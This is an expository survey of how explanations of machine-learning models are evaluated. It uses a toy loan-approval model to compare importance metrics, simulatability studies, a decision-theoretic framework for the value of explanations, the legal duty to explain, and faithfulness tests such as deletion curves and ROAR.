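Suppose that the eight possible loan applicants are equally common and that the lender's decision is right for all of them, so the error rate starts at zero. Shuffling the salary values gives each applicant a 50% chance of appearing to have a salary. This matters only to the four applicants without savings, whose decisions change half the time, so the error rate rises to 4/8 × 1/2 = 0.25. Shuffling savings also raises it to 0.25. Shuffling the payment record leaves it at zero, because the payment record never changes a decision.

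The result depends on the error measure. If the analyst measures the average squared change in the score instead, the three values are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.02, or 45%, 45% and 10% of the total. Shuffling also produces applicants who don't exist, as interventional SHAP does.

Partial dependence shows how the average output changes as one feature takes different values:

PDₖ(v) = average over applicants of f(v for feature k, own values elsewhere)

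For the loan model, the average score is 0.5 if nobody has a salary and 0.8 if everyone does. This rise of 0.3 is the average of a 0.6 rise for applicants without savings and no rise for those with savings. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots instead draw a separate line for each applicant, so some lines would rise by 0.6 and others would stay flat.

### The Holistic AI metrics

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) reduces plots to single numbers because plots are hard to monitor automatically. The metrics rate the model instead of the explanation method. The researchers, several of whom work at the London company Holistic AI, intend the metrics to help organisations weigh a model's accuracy against its explainability.

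One group of metrics measures how far importance is concentrated in a few features. The *alpha score* is the proportion of features needed to reach a chosen share α of the total importance:

alpha score = k / F

where F is the number of features and k is the smallest number of top features whose shares add up to at least α. With α = 0.8 and the shares above, salary and savings reach 90% together, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67. Lower scores are supposed to mean a model that is easier to explain.

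A related metric, *spread divergence*, compares the importance profile P with a uniform profile U, in which every feature matters equally:

spread divergence = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(U‖M), with M = (P + U)/2

Here KL(P‖M) = Σ Pⱼ·log₂(Pⱼ/Mⱼ), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A score near zero means all features matter about equally, and a higher score means importance is more concentrated in a few features.

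The *fluctuation ratio* measures how often a partial dependence curve changes direction. Suppose the average score is 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 at five rising levels of income. The curve goes up, down, up and up, so it changes direction at two of the three interior points, and the ratio is 0.67. A steadily rising curve has a ratio of zero. The size of each change doesn't affect the ratio, so a dip of 0.001 counts as much as a dip of 0.5.

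*Importance stability* concerns local explanations. It checks whether a feature has the same share of importance for every applicant:

stability of feature j = 1 − Vⱼ / [μⱼ(1 − μⱼ)]

where μⱼ is the feature's average share, Vⱼ is the variance of its shares, and the denominator is the largest variance possible with that average. Take three approved applicants with clean records, of whom one has both salary and savings, one has only a salary and one has only savings. With the all-zero baseline, salary accounts for 37.5%, 75% and 0% of their Shapley values. Its stability is 0.6, while the payment record, at 25% for each of them, scores a perfect 1.

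Munoz and colleagues also fit a three-level decision tree to each model's outputs. *Surrogate fidelity* is the share of cases in which the tree's output matches the model's. For the loan decisions it would be 1, since a tree that splits on salary and then savings reproduces every decision.

They applied the metrics to four models that predict income from census data:

| Model | Accuracy | Alpha score (lower is better) | Fluctuation ratio (lower is better) | Surrogate fidelity (higher is better) |
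|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.849 | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.856 |
| XGBoost | 0.874 | 0.083 | 0.206 | 0.876 |
| Logistic regression | 0.850 | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.895 |
| Neural network | 0.844 | 0.208 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

XGBoost has the most concentrated importance and the least regular response curves, so it is either the most or the least explainable model, depending on the metric. The neural network has much smoother curves than the random forest, but that does not make its weights easier to read.

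The definitions of importance stability and a similar metric, rank consistency, also conflict with the published results. Both metrics are defined so that 1 is best, but the results tables give 0 as the ideal, and the discussion treats XGBoost's higher figure for importance stability as a sign of greater instability. An auditor who applied a threshold from the tables to scores computed from the formulas would approve the wrong models.

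### What a concentrated profile leaves out

Suppose a second lender approves only applicants who have both a salary and savings, and is also always right. Shuffling salary now affects only applicants with savings, and changes the decision for half of them. The importances are again 0.25, 0.25 and zero, so both lenders get the same concentration score. But the first lender would approve an applicant with a salary and no savings, and the second would refuse them. Someone who knows only that two features account for all the importance cannot predict either decision.

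Concentration scores also depend on how the analyst counts features. If the first lender adds 27 columns that its model ignores, the alpha score falls from 0.67 to 2/30, or about 0.07, although the model is unchanged. Spread divergence has a similar fault. A model that uses a single feature scores 0.46 if there are three columns and 0.89 if there are thirty. This can happen with ordinary data, because analysts often split one question, such as a person's level of education, into a separate column for each answer.

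A high stability score is not always desirable either. Salary scored only 0.6 in the example because it affected the model's decisions more for some applicants than for others. A faithful explanation has to reflect that difference. A model in which each feature has the same importance for everyone is simpler but not necessarily better.

Munoz and colleagues distinguish computational metrics like theirs from those that measure people's satisfaction or performance, and their calculations include no measure of people's understanding. Their suggestion that organisations use the metrics to monitor successive versions of one model is easier to defend. If surrogate fidelity falls sharply after an update, the model has changed and someone should investigate, whether or not the old score meant that people understood it. However, importance rankings in credit models can be unstable for other reasons,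 which a later section covers.

### Rank graduation and the SAFE measures

The statisticians Paolo Giudici and Emanuela Raffinetti wanted risk managers to be able to put explainability on the same scale as a system's other properties. Their SAFE measures cover sustainability (resistance to disturbances in the data), accuracy, fairness and explainability, and all four compare rankings. The basic quantity is *rank graduation accuracy*, or RGA. It measures how well one set of numbers, p, puts the cases in order of another set, y:

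RGA(y, p) = [R(p) − R(worst)] / [R(best) − R(worst)]

To find R, the analyst puts the y values in a given order, multiplies each by its position (1, 2, 3 and so on), and adds up the results. The order is lowest y to highest for R(best), highest y to lowest for R(worst), and lowest p to highest for R(p). A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores 0, and one with no information scores 0.5.

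*Rank graduation explainability*, or RGE, compares the model's full outputs with its outputs when one feature is unavailable:

RGEₖ = 1 − RGA(full outputs, outputs without feature k)

The eight loan applicants' scores, in ascending order, are 0.1, 0.3, three of 0.7 and three of 0.9, so R(best) is 28.0 and R(worst) is 18.8. If the analyst removes the payment record by setting it to 0 for everyone, the two refused applicants tie at 0.1 and the six approved ones tie at 0.7. Each tied applicant is then assigned the average of the group's original scores, which is 0.2 for the refused applicants and 0.8 for the approved ones, so R(p) = 3 × 0.2 + 33 × 0.8 = 27.0. RGA is 8.2/9.2, or 0.89, and the payment record's RGE is 0.11. The same calculation gives an RGE of 0.15 for salary, 0.15 for savings and 0.33 for removing both.

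All SAFE measures use the same type of comparison, so a risk manager can put them side by side in one report. But RGE is another importance score, because it measures how much a feature affects the ranking of applicants. The payment record gets 0.11 although it affects no decision, and removing features in a different way could give different values. Like the Holistic AI metrics, RGE does not measure whether an applicant or a loan officer can understand the result.

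### Matching explanation methods to the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues worked out which properties each article of the AI Act requires of an explanation, then rated ten model-agnostic methods on those properties from 1 to 5. In their reading, Article 86 requires explanations that leave out irrelevant features, include all the relevant ones, and are stable and short. It also partly requires resistance to manipulation. They excluded methods of the wrong type, such as partial dependence, which cannot explain a single decision.

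A method's score for an article is the average of its scores on the required groups of properties, and within each group

group score = Σ λₛ·mₛ / Σ λₛ

where mₛ is the method's mark for property s divided by 5. The weight λₛ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The published marks give these results for Article 86:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
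|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules extracted with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation under Article 11, with 0.76.

The marks are judgements based on the literature, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one. They say the marks are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study and that the scores do not prove legal compliance. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but they did not vary the marks in this test.

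SHAP's lead depends heavily on its perfect marks for faithfulness. The study gives these marks to exact Shapley values and concedes that approximations can be less faithful. Marques-Silva and Huang would dispute the marks even for exact values, because they found that exact Shapley values often assign importance to features that have no bearing on the decision. If both faithfulness marks fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's overall score would be 0.67, just behind anchors.

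The choice of which properties to score matters as much as the marks given. Krutský and colleagues also consider what different audiences need, and for people affected by a decision they give priority to explanations that are intuitive and suggest an action. Sovrano and colleagues do not score whether an explanation suggests an action, which is the main strength of counterfactuals. Yet the Court of Justice specifically said that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be sufficient under the GDPR. A bank that chose SHAP because it ranked first could therefore overlook this simpler kind of explanation, although Sovrano and colleagues do suggest adding counterfactuals as a way of presenting SHAP's results.

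No method in the ranking can supply everything Article 86 requires. The person is entitled to know the system's role in the decision, including whether the loan officer followed the score, overrode it or never looked at it. Querying the model cannot reveal this, so the bank has to record it separately.

### Who checks the explanation

In most of these arrangements, the company that built or uses the system also produces its explanations and scores. A company with an interest in the outcome can produce misleading explanations, so good documentation is weaker evidence when nobody outside the company has tested the system.

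The law provides for some outside checks. Under the GDPR, a court or supervisory authority can examine material that the company refuses to show the applicant. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, a public body that protects fundamental rights can request technical testing of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether the company has broken the law. Model-agnostic methods suit such tests, and testers can compare the results with the provider's explanations.

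## The view that an explanation is as good as the decision it supports

An audit can show that a lender's explanations are stable, short and well documented, but not whether they help loan officers make better decisions. Some researchers would judge an explanation only by whether it improves decisions, and they see no worth in it apart from a task, such as choosing whom to lend to, finding a fault in a model or deciding whether to appeal. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticizes the many researchers who instead prove that an explanation is faithful, which may or may not help people use it, or ask people whether they find it intuitive.

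This view implies that some systems need no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out. For example, a clinical system might aim to lower cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment.

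### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For a diagnostic model, researchers would compare how well doctors diagnose patients with and without the model's explanations. They should also measure how much human-written explanations help with the same task. This gives the most direct evidence of usefulness, but experts' time is expensive and the experiments are hard to design well.

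*Human-grounded* evaluation still tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output under time pressure. Volunteers cost less than doctors and are easier to recruit, so studies can be larger. But the simplified task may omit what makes the real one difficult. For example, volunteers who assess invented loan applications don't face the losses a lender would if a borrower defaulted.

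*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy, such as the number of features in an explanation. It is the cheapest kind and needs no ethics approval, but it depends on earlier evidence that the proxy matters to people. Munoz and colleagues' alpha score is one such proxy.

### Simulatability: predicting what the model will do

The most common human-grounded test measures *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. The effect of an explanation is the difference it makes:

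gain = accuracy of predictions with explanations − accuracy without them

Suppose a loan officer knows only that the model approved Applicant One, who has a salary, savings and a clean payment record, and refused Applicant Two, who has only a clean record. The officer might guess that the model requires more than one good point, and so predict a refusal for someone who has only savings. An explanation that either a salary or savings is enough for approval would correct that prediction.

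In *forward simulation*, people predict the output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then consider a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people which change would produce a desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale.

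Simulation tests are easy to get wrong. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it can read off the model's prediction for that case. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different cases from the ones they explained. They also measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations of the same examples, and included enough model errors that people could not succeed by guessing the true label. They required a prediction for every case, because letting people skip cases, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when testing anchors, favours narrow rules.

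They collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates about the outputs of two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted income. The table gives the change in the undergraduates' accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the five methods tested. The first two columns combine both kinds of simulation, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward | Counterfactual |
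|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototypes (similar known cases) | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Combination of methods | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and they are modest evidence for LIME and prototypes, because with twenty comparisons across the five methods, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. They rated the combined explanations among the best, although these produced no clear improvement.

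A later experiment, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), let participants edit examples and watch the model's predictions and explanations change. They still predicted its outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help even when the model was linear.

Some researchers replace the human participants with software. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains one model to imitate the black box with explanations and another to imitate it without them, then compares their accuracy. This is cheaper than testing people, but it turns simulatability into a functionally grounded proxy, which is useful only if the software learns from explanations as people do.

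Simulatability also differs from usefulness. A loan officer who can already see the model's output gains little from predicting it. The officer needs to know when the output is wrong, and someone could predict every output of a bad model and still make bad loans by following it.

### A framework for valuing explanations

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to measure how much an explanation improves a decision. A decision task has these parts:

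- *States*: the possible facts that the decision-maker is uncertain about, such as whether an applicant would repay, with a prior probability for each.
- *Actions*: the available choices, here to lend or refuse.
- *Utility*: a score u(a, s) for taking action a in state s, here 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.
- *Signals*: the information available before the decision, which consists of the application X, the model's prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z.

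The framework compares people with an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each state occurs with each signal, and always takes the best action. Its expected score with signal V is

R(V) = E over v of [ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

Without any signal, it must take the same action every time, and its score is R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a, s)].

Suppose the eight possible loan applicants are equally common and the six with a salary or savings would repay. Lending to everyone scores 0.75. The ideal reasoner reads the applications and scores 1. A loan officer sees the applications and the model's predictions, but wrongly refuses the applicant who has savings, no salary and missed payments. The officer is right about seven of the eight and scores 0.875.

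Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation:

| Value | Definition | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(X) − R(∅) | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(H) | 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 |
| Behavioural | People's score with the explanation − their score without it | 0.9375 − 0.875 = 0.0625 |

H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. R(H) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions, so it measures how much information they contain. If an officer were wrong every time, R(H) would be 1, because the reasoner could reverse every decision. The behavioural figure assumes that the officer, after learning that savings alone are enough for the model, lends to the eighth applicant half the time, so the explanation achieves half of the possible improvement.

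The theoretical value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation method. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the value can be used to identify tasks where no explanation could help much. If 99% of applicants repaid, lending to everyone would score 0.99, and the best explanation could add at most 0.01.

To compare methods, they split the theoretical value in two. The *independent* part, R(Z) − R(∅), is what the explanation by itself reveals about the state, and the *contextual* part, R(X) − R(Z), is what the reader must still get from the application. In the loan example, a list of all three Shapley values under the all-zero baseline has an independent value of 0.25, because it shows whether the applicant has a salary or savings. The payment record's Shapley value alone has an independent value of zero. An explanation with a low independent value can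 still be useful. A statement of the model's overall accuracy is the same for every applicant, but it may help an officer decide when to rely on other knowledge.

The results also depend on the utility function. The economics paper *explaining models* finds that a simple linear explanation can be as good as understanding the true model for someone who wants the best average payoff, but worthless for someone guarding against the worst case. When the right utility function is unclear, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the values for a class of functions and reporting the lowest.

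### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

By Bayes' rule, the reasoner's belief about state s after seeing all three signals is proportional to

p(s, x, ŷ) · p(z | x, ŷ, s)

The input and the prediction completely determine the explanation, so the second factor is 1 for the explanation the method produces, whether or not the applicant would repay. It cancels out, leaving p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ). The reasoner therefore has the same beliefs with or without the explanation, takes the same action and gets the same score. LIME's random sampling does not change this, because the random numbers carry no information about the applicant. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner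 who sees every input the model uses.

The proof assumes a reasoner who already knows how salary, savings and payment records relate to repayment. No loan officer knows this exactly, and lenders build models to estimate it. The result therefore allows explanations to be useful, but they can help someone who has the input and the prediction only because that person's knowledge or reasoning is limited. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) similarly defends the ideal reasoner as an upper bound, not a description of people.

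Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limitation. Some people extract too little from the input, like a loan officer who skims a long application and misses the applicant's savings. Others have the right beliefs but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation could direct the first group to the relevant entry and help the second judge whether to trust the prediction. But someone who knows nothing about lending or the model has no basis for assessing the entry or the prediction, and would need a more direct statement, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

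### The medical example

In the medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that does not, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Guo and colleagues estimated the probabilities from hospital records and chest X-rays, and used blood tests to determine which patients had heart problems.

The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline score, so better use of the patient data could improve decisions noticeably. Two kinds of similar past case revealed more about the disease than the feature scores from LIME and SHAP did, but all four types of explanation had independent values well below 0.12.

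The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the simulated human decisions contained little useful information beyond the prior. These decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, not from doctors choosing whether to order biopsies. The example therefore shows how to calculate the potential benefit but provides no evidence that explanations would help doctors.

The estimates are also approximate. Every X-ray is different, so an ideal reasoner given the raw data would appear to predict perfectly by memorising each one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on separate data. Strictly, the bound then holds only for people who see the grouped data, and someone who looks at the full X-ray could exceed it.

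### Re-analysis of two earlier studies

Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to two experiments with people. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Highlighted important words | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
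| Deception | Similar reviews | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Deception | Randomly highlighted words | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Sentiment, books | Four types | 0.00 to 0.01 (averages) |
| Sentiment, beer | Four types | −0.02 to 0.00 (averages) |

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how well people did without explanations. People were poor at detecting deception unaided, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available improvement, so explanations had a lot to add. People could already judge sentiment, and most of the explanations gave them almost no new information. Guo and colleagues say they could have predicted the disappointing sentiment results from their calculations, and they recommend piloting a task without explanations first. This is plausible, but they made the comparison after the results were known, and two experiments are a small test.

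The result for random highlighting is harder to explain. Random highlighting carries no information about how the model reached its prediction, yet it improved accuracy by 0.07, and its interval overlaps with the one for genuine highlighting. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to accept the model's predictions. If an explanation is worth whatever it adds to decisions, the random highlights were worth almost as much as the real ones. An earlier blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), suggests that explanations might have value "regardless of how meaningless" they are if they improve decisions.

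### Explanations owed to people

Many philosophers think that institutions owe people explanations whether or not these improve accuracy. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes teachers in Washington, D.C. who lost their jobs partly because of a secret scoring model that nobody could explain to them. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to follow an institution's rules and challenge its mistakes. Participants interviewed for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) also wanted explanations so that they could appeal, and some saw them as a sign of respect.

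The framework can cover appeals if we treat the refused applicant as the decision-maker. The state is whether the lender made a mistake, and the actions are to appeal or accept the refusal. Suppose a tenth of refusals result from recording errors and applicants, who do not know the lender's rule, never appeal. They make the right choice 90% of the time. If the explanation lists the recorded entries and everyone affected notices the error, this rises to 100%, so the explanation has a behavioural value of 0.1.

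This approach also shows which explanations fail. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as having enough information to demand that the institution revoke a decision. They argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. If a clerk overlooked Applicant Two's savings, "a salary would have secured the loan" is true of the recorded application but doesn't expose the mistake, while "savings would have secured the loan" does, because the applicant has savings. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals themselves. Applicant Two could then enter the correct details and see the model approve the loan.

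Respect is harder to include in this view. *Explanation* (Dowek, 2023) holds that explaining a refusal treats the customer as a rational being on the same level as the clerk. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reports a similar argument that people's ability to steer outcomes matters even if the outcomes stay the same. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that those who govern must be able to explain even their right decisions to the political community, because citizens otherwise cannot tell whether those in power are using it legitimately.

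In the framework, utility depends only on the action and the state, so an explanation that changes no action is worth nothing. A defender could add a reward for receiving an explanation, but this would assume the point in dispute, and a convincing false explanation could receive the same reward as a true one. A defender could also deny that there is a duty to explain decisions. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. If the right does exist, better decisions are not enough to satisfy it. Highlighting random words in an application might help a lender's officers make better decisions, but it would not give the applicant the reasons for a refusal.

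## Whether faithfulness can be measured

Highlighting random words may improve people's decisions, but it is not a faithful explanation. The faithfulness of a genuine explanation is difficult to measure because, although researchers can check a classifier's answers against the right ones, they usually have no correct explanation to check against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance.

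If a heat map for a picture of a bird highlights the sky, the explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relies on the sky. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) notes that people cannot confidently tell these cases apart from the explanation alone. Researchers have therefore devised many tests that need no human judges. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such tests, for faithfulness and other properties, and sorted the tests into 41 groups.

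Most faithfulness tests change the features that an explanation identifies as important, query the model again, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### The main metrics

In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, R is the set of features the explanation selects, and φ is a list of attributions. Removed features take their baseline value, which is 0 in the loan example.

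- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score when the selected features are missing: s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall in the score when only the selected features remain: s(x) − s(x with only R). Lower is better, so a set that is enough by itself scores zero.
- A *deletion curve* tracks the score as the analyst removes features one after another, starting with the most important. A smaller area under the curve is better.
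- An *insertion curve* starts from an empty input and restores features in the same order. A larger area is better.
- *Infidelity* compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that occurs: E over I of [ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ], where I is a random change to the input. Lower is better.
- *Faithfulness correlation* takes random groups S of n features and correlates the sum of their attributions with the fall in the score when they are removed: Corr over S of [ Σφᵢ for i in S, s(x) − s(x without S) ]. A value of 1 is best.
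- *Remove-and-retrain* (ROAR) removes the top-ranked features from every example in the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures its accuracy. A larger loss of accuracy is better.

A simpler check is whether the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that any method with the efficiency property passes this check by definition. For Applicant One, splitting that difference equally among the three features passes as well as the Shapley values do.

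### Opposite answers for Applicant One

Suppose one explanation of Applicant One's score selects only the salary (A), and another selects only the clean payment record (C). The first two metrics rank them in opposite orders:

| Selected features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {C} | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| {A, C} | 0.2 | 0 |

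Comprehensiveness gives {A} a score of zero because savings (B) can substitute for the salary. One scores 0.7 with only the salary and 0.3 with only the payment record, so {A} does much better than the payment record on sufficiency. The two measures still disagree when the explanation can name two features. The best pair for comprehensiveness is salary and savings, while the best pair for sufficiency is one of those two and the payment record.

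The curves conflict even more sharply. The areas below are based on a total width of 1 for each curve. Swapping A and B would change nothing.

| Order of importance | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| C, A, B | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A, C, B | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The order A, C, B is the best possible for insertion and the worst possible for deletion.

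A single metric can also give opposite results when the analyst changes a setting. In one example, the Shapley values for salary, savings and payment record are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the analyst removes one feature at a time, the faithfulness correlation is −1, because the payment record has the smallest value but is the only feature whose removal lowers the score. If the analyst removes two at a time, the correlation is +1, because removing salary and savings together lowers the score most. The attributions 0, 0 and 0.2, which come from removing each feature alone, have a correlation of +1 for single removals and −1 for pairs.

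Infidelity behaves similarly. When the random changes remove one feature at a time, the second set of attributions scores a perfect 0 and the Shapley values score 0.06. When the changes cover all seven possible groups equally, the Shapley values do better, at 0.05 against 0.10. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the metric, showed that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of change. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

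We know the loan model's output for all eight possible inputs, but we still cannot tell whether {A} or {C} is the more faithful explanation. The missing answer key therefore cannot be the only problem.

### Inputs the model never saw

Removing features also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. If every real applicant has either both salary and savings or neither, removing applicant One's salary produces a combination that no real applicant has. The comprehensiveness of {A} is 0 for the original formula but 0.6 for 0.1 + 0.6·A + 0.2·C, even though the two formulas give the same output for every real applicant.

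The problem is worse in images, because no pixel value means "absent". Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification. In a deletion test, the original drop would count as evidence for the explanation, even though much of it came from showing the network a kind of picture it had never seen.

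The choice of baseline can also change which method ranks best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed markedly with the baseline. The paper proved that this happens even for linear models. For example, if the function 3x₁ + x₂ has inputs 1 and 5, setting the first input to zero changes the output by 3 and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, so the second matters more. If the same amount of noise is added to each input instead, the first has three times as much effect on the output. Methods that multiply each weight by its input are therefore best under the zero baseline, while methods that report only the weights are best under the noise baseline.

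Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of baseline, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. They suspect that the test mostly measures how quickly a method gets the network back to familiar images. Among the baselines they tried, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. To improve this trade-off, they propose using an artificial image designed to activate no features in the network's second-to-last layer, but this requires access to the network's internals.

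A control with random importance scores can reveal when a test has stopped working. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heat maps for a network that classified breast MRI scans. They removed image patches in order of importance, in four different ways, and compared the maps with a random order. The table gives deletion areas (lower is better) for the random order and the two best heat-map methods, both of which use the network's internals.

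| How patches are removed | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best methods were barely distinguishable from chance. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think the patches disrupted the network wherever they appeared. Attention masking, which makes the network skip a patch, clearly separated the same methods from chance, but someone who can only query the model cannot use it. The network was right about only 57% of the test scans, so the rankings of methods may not hold for a more accurate network.

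### What retraining measures instead

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. ROAR trains a new model on the altered data, so the replacement value is no longer unfamiliar, and any loss of accuracy must come from the missing information.

They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

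In ROAR tests on three large image collections, three widely used methods, including integrated gradients, identified important pixels no better than random selection did. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better than chance. All three standard methods had appeared to work when tested without retraining.

ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR's results as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. For example, an explanation that names salary is correct for the formula that uses salary and ignores savings. But in the population where salary and savings always occur together, if the analyst removes the salary column and retrains, the new model can learn the same decisions from savings and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then count the correct explanation as a failure.

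Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that, although a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed features mattered, the absence of a fall may only mean that other features carry the same information. They recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last feature carrying that information is removed. ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether one applicant's explanation is faithful. It also requires the training data and a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

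### Testing the metrics

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods that psychologists use to judge tests of qualities nobody can observe directly. A valid test measures what it should, and a reliable one gives consistent results. The researchers had no correct explanations to compare against, so they could not check whether the metrics were valid. They checked reliability instead, because an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

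They used a network that classified small images with 86% accuracy, four explanation methods and an edge detector, which outlines objects without consulting the network at all. One check asked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order for every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means the same ranking every time, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

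They also compared the metrics with each other. A deletion test can remove the most important pixels first, which should make the score fall fast, or the least important first, which should make it fall slowly. The two versions ranked the methods in opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best in the second version. The correlation between the first version and a faithfulness score computed one pixel at a time ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method.

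Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they present the results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. A low alpha may also occur because different methods really are better for different images. That would not explain the edge detector's success.

Tasks with known answers offer a more direct test of validity. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way, and Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to do the same for ROAR. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build images with known correct explanations, but could do so only for very simple models, whose results did not resemble those from more complex ones. A metric that works on tasks with known answers may therefore still fail on the models people need to explain.

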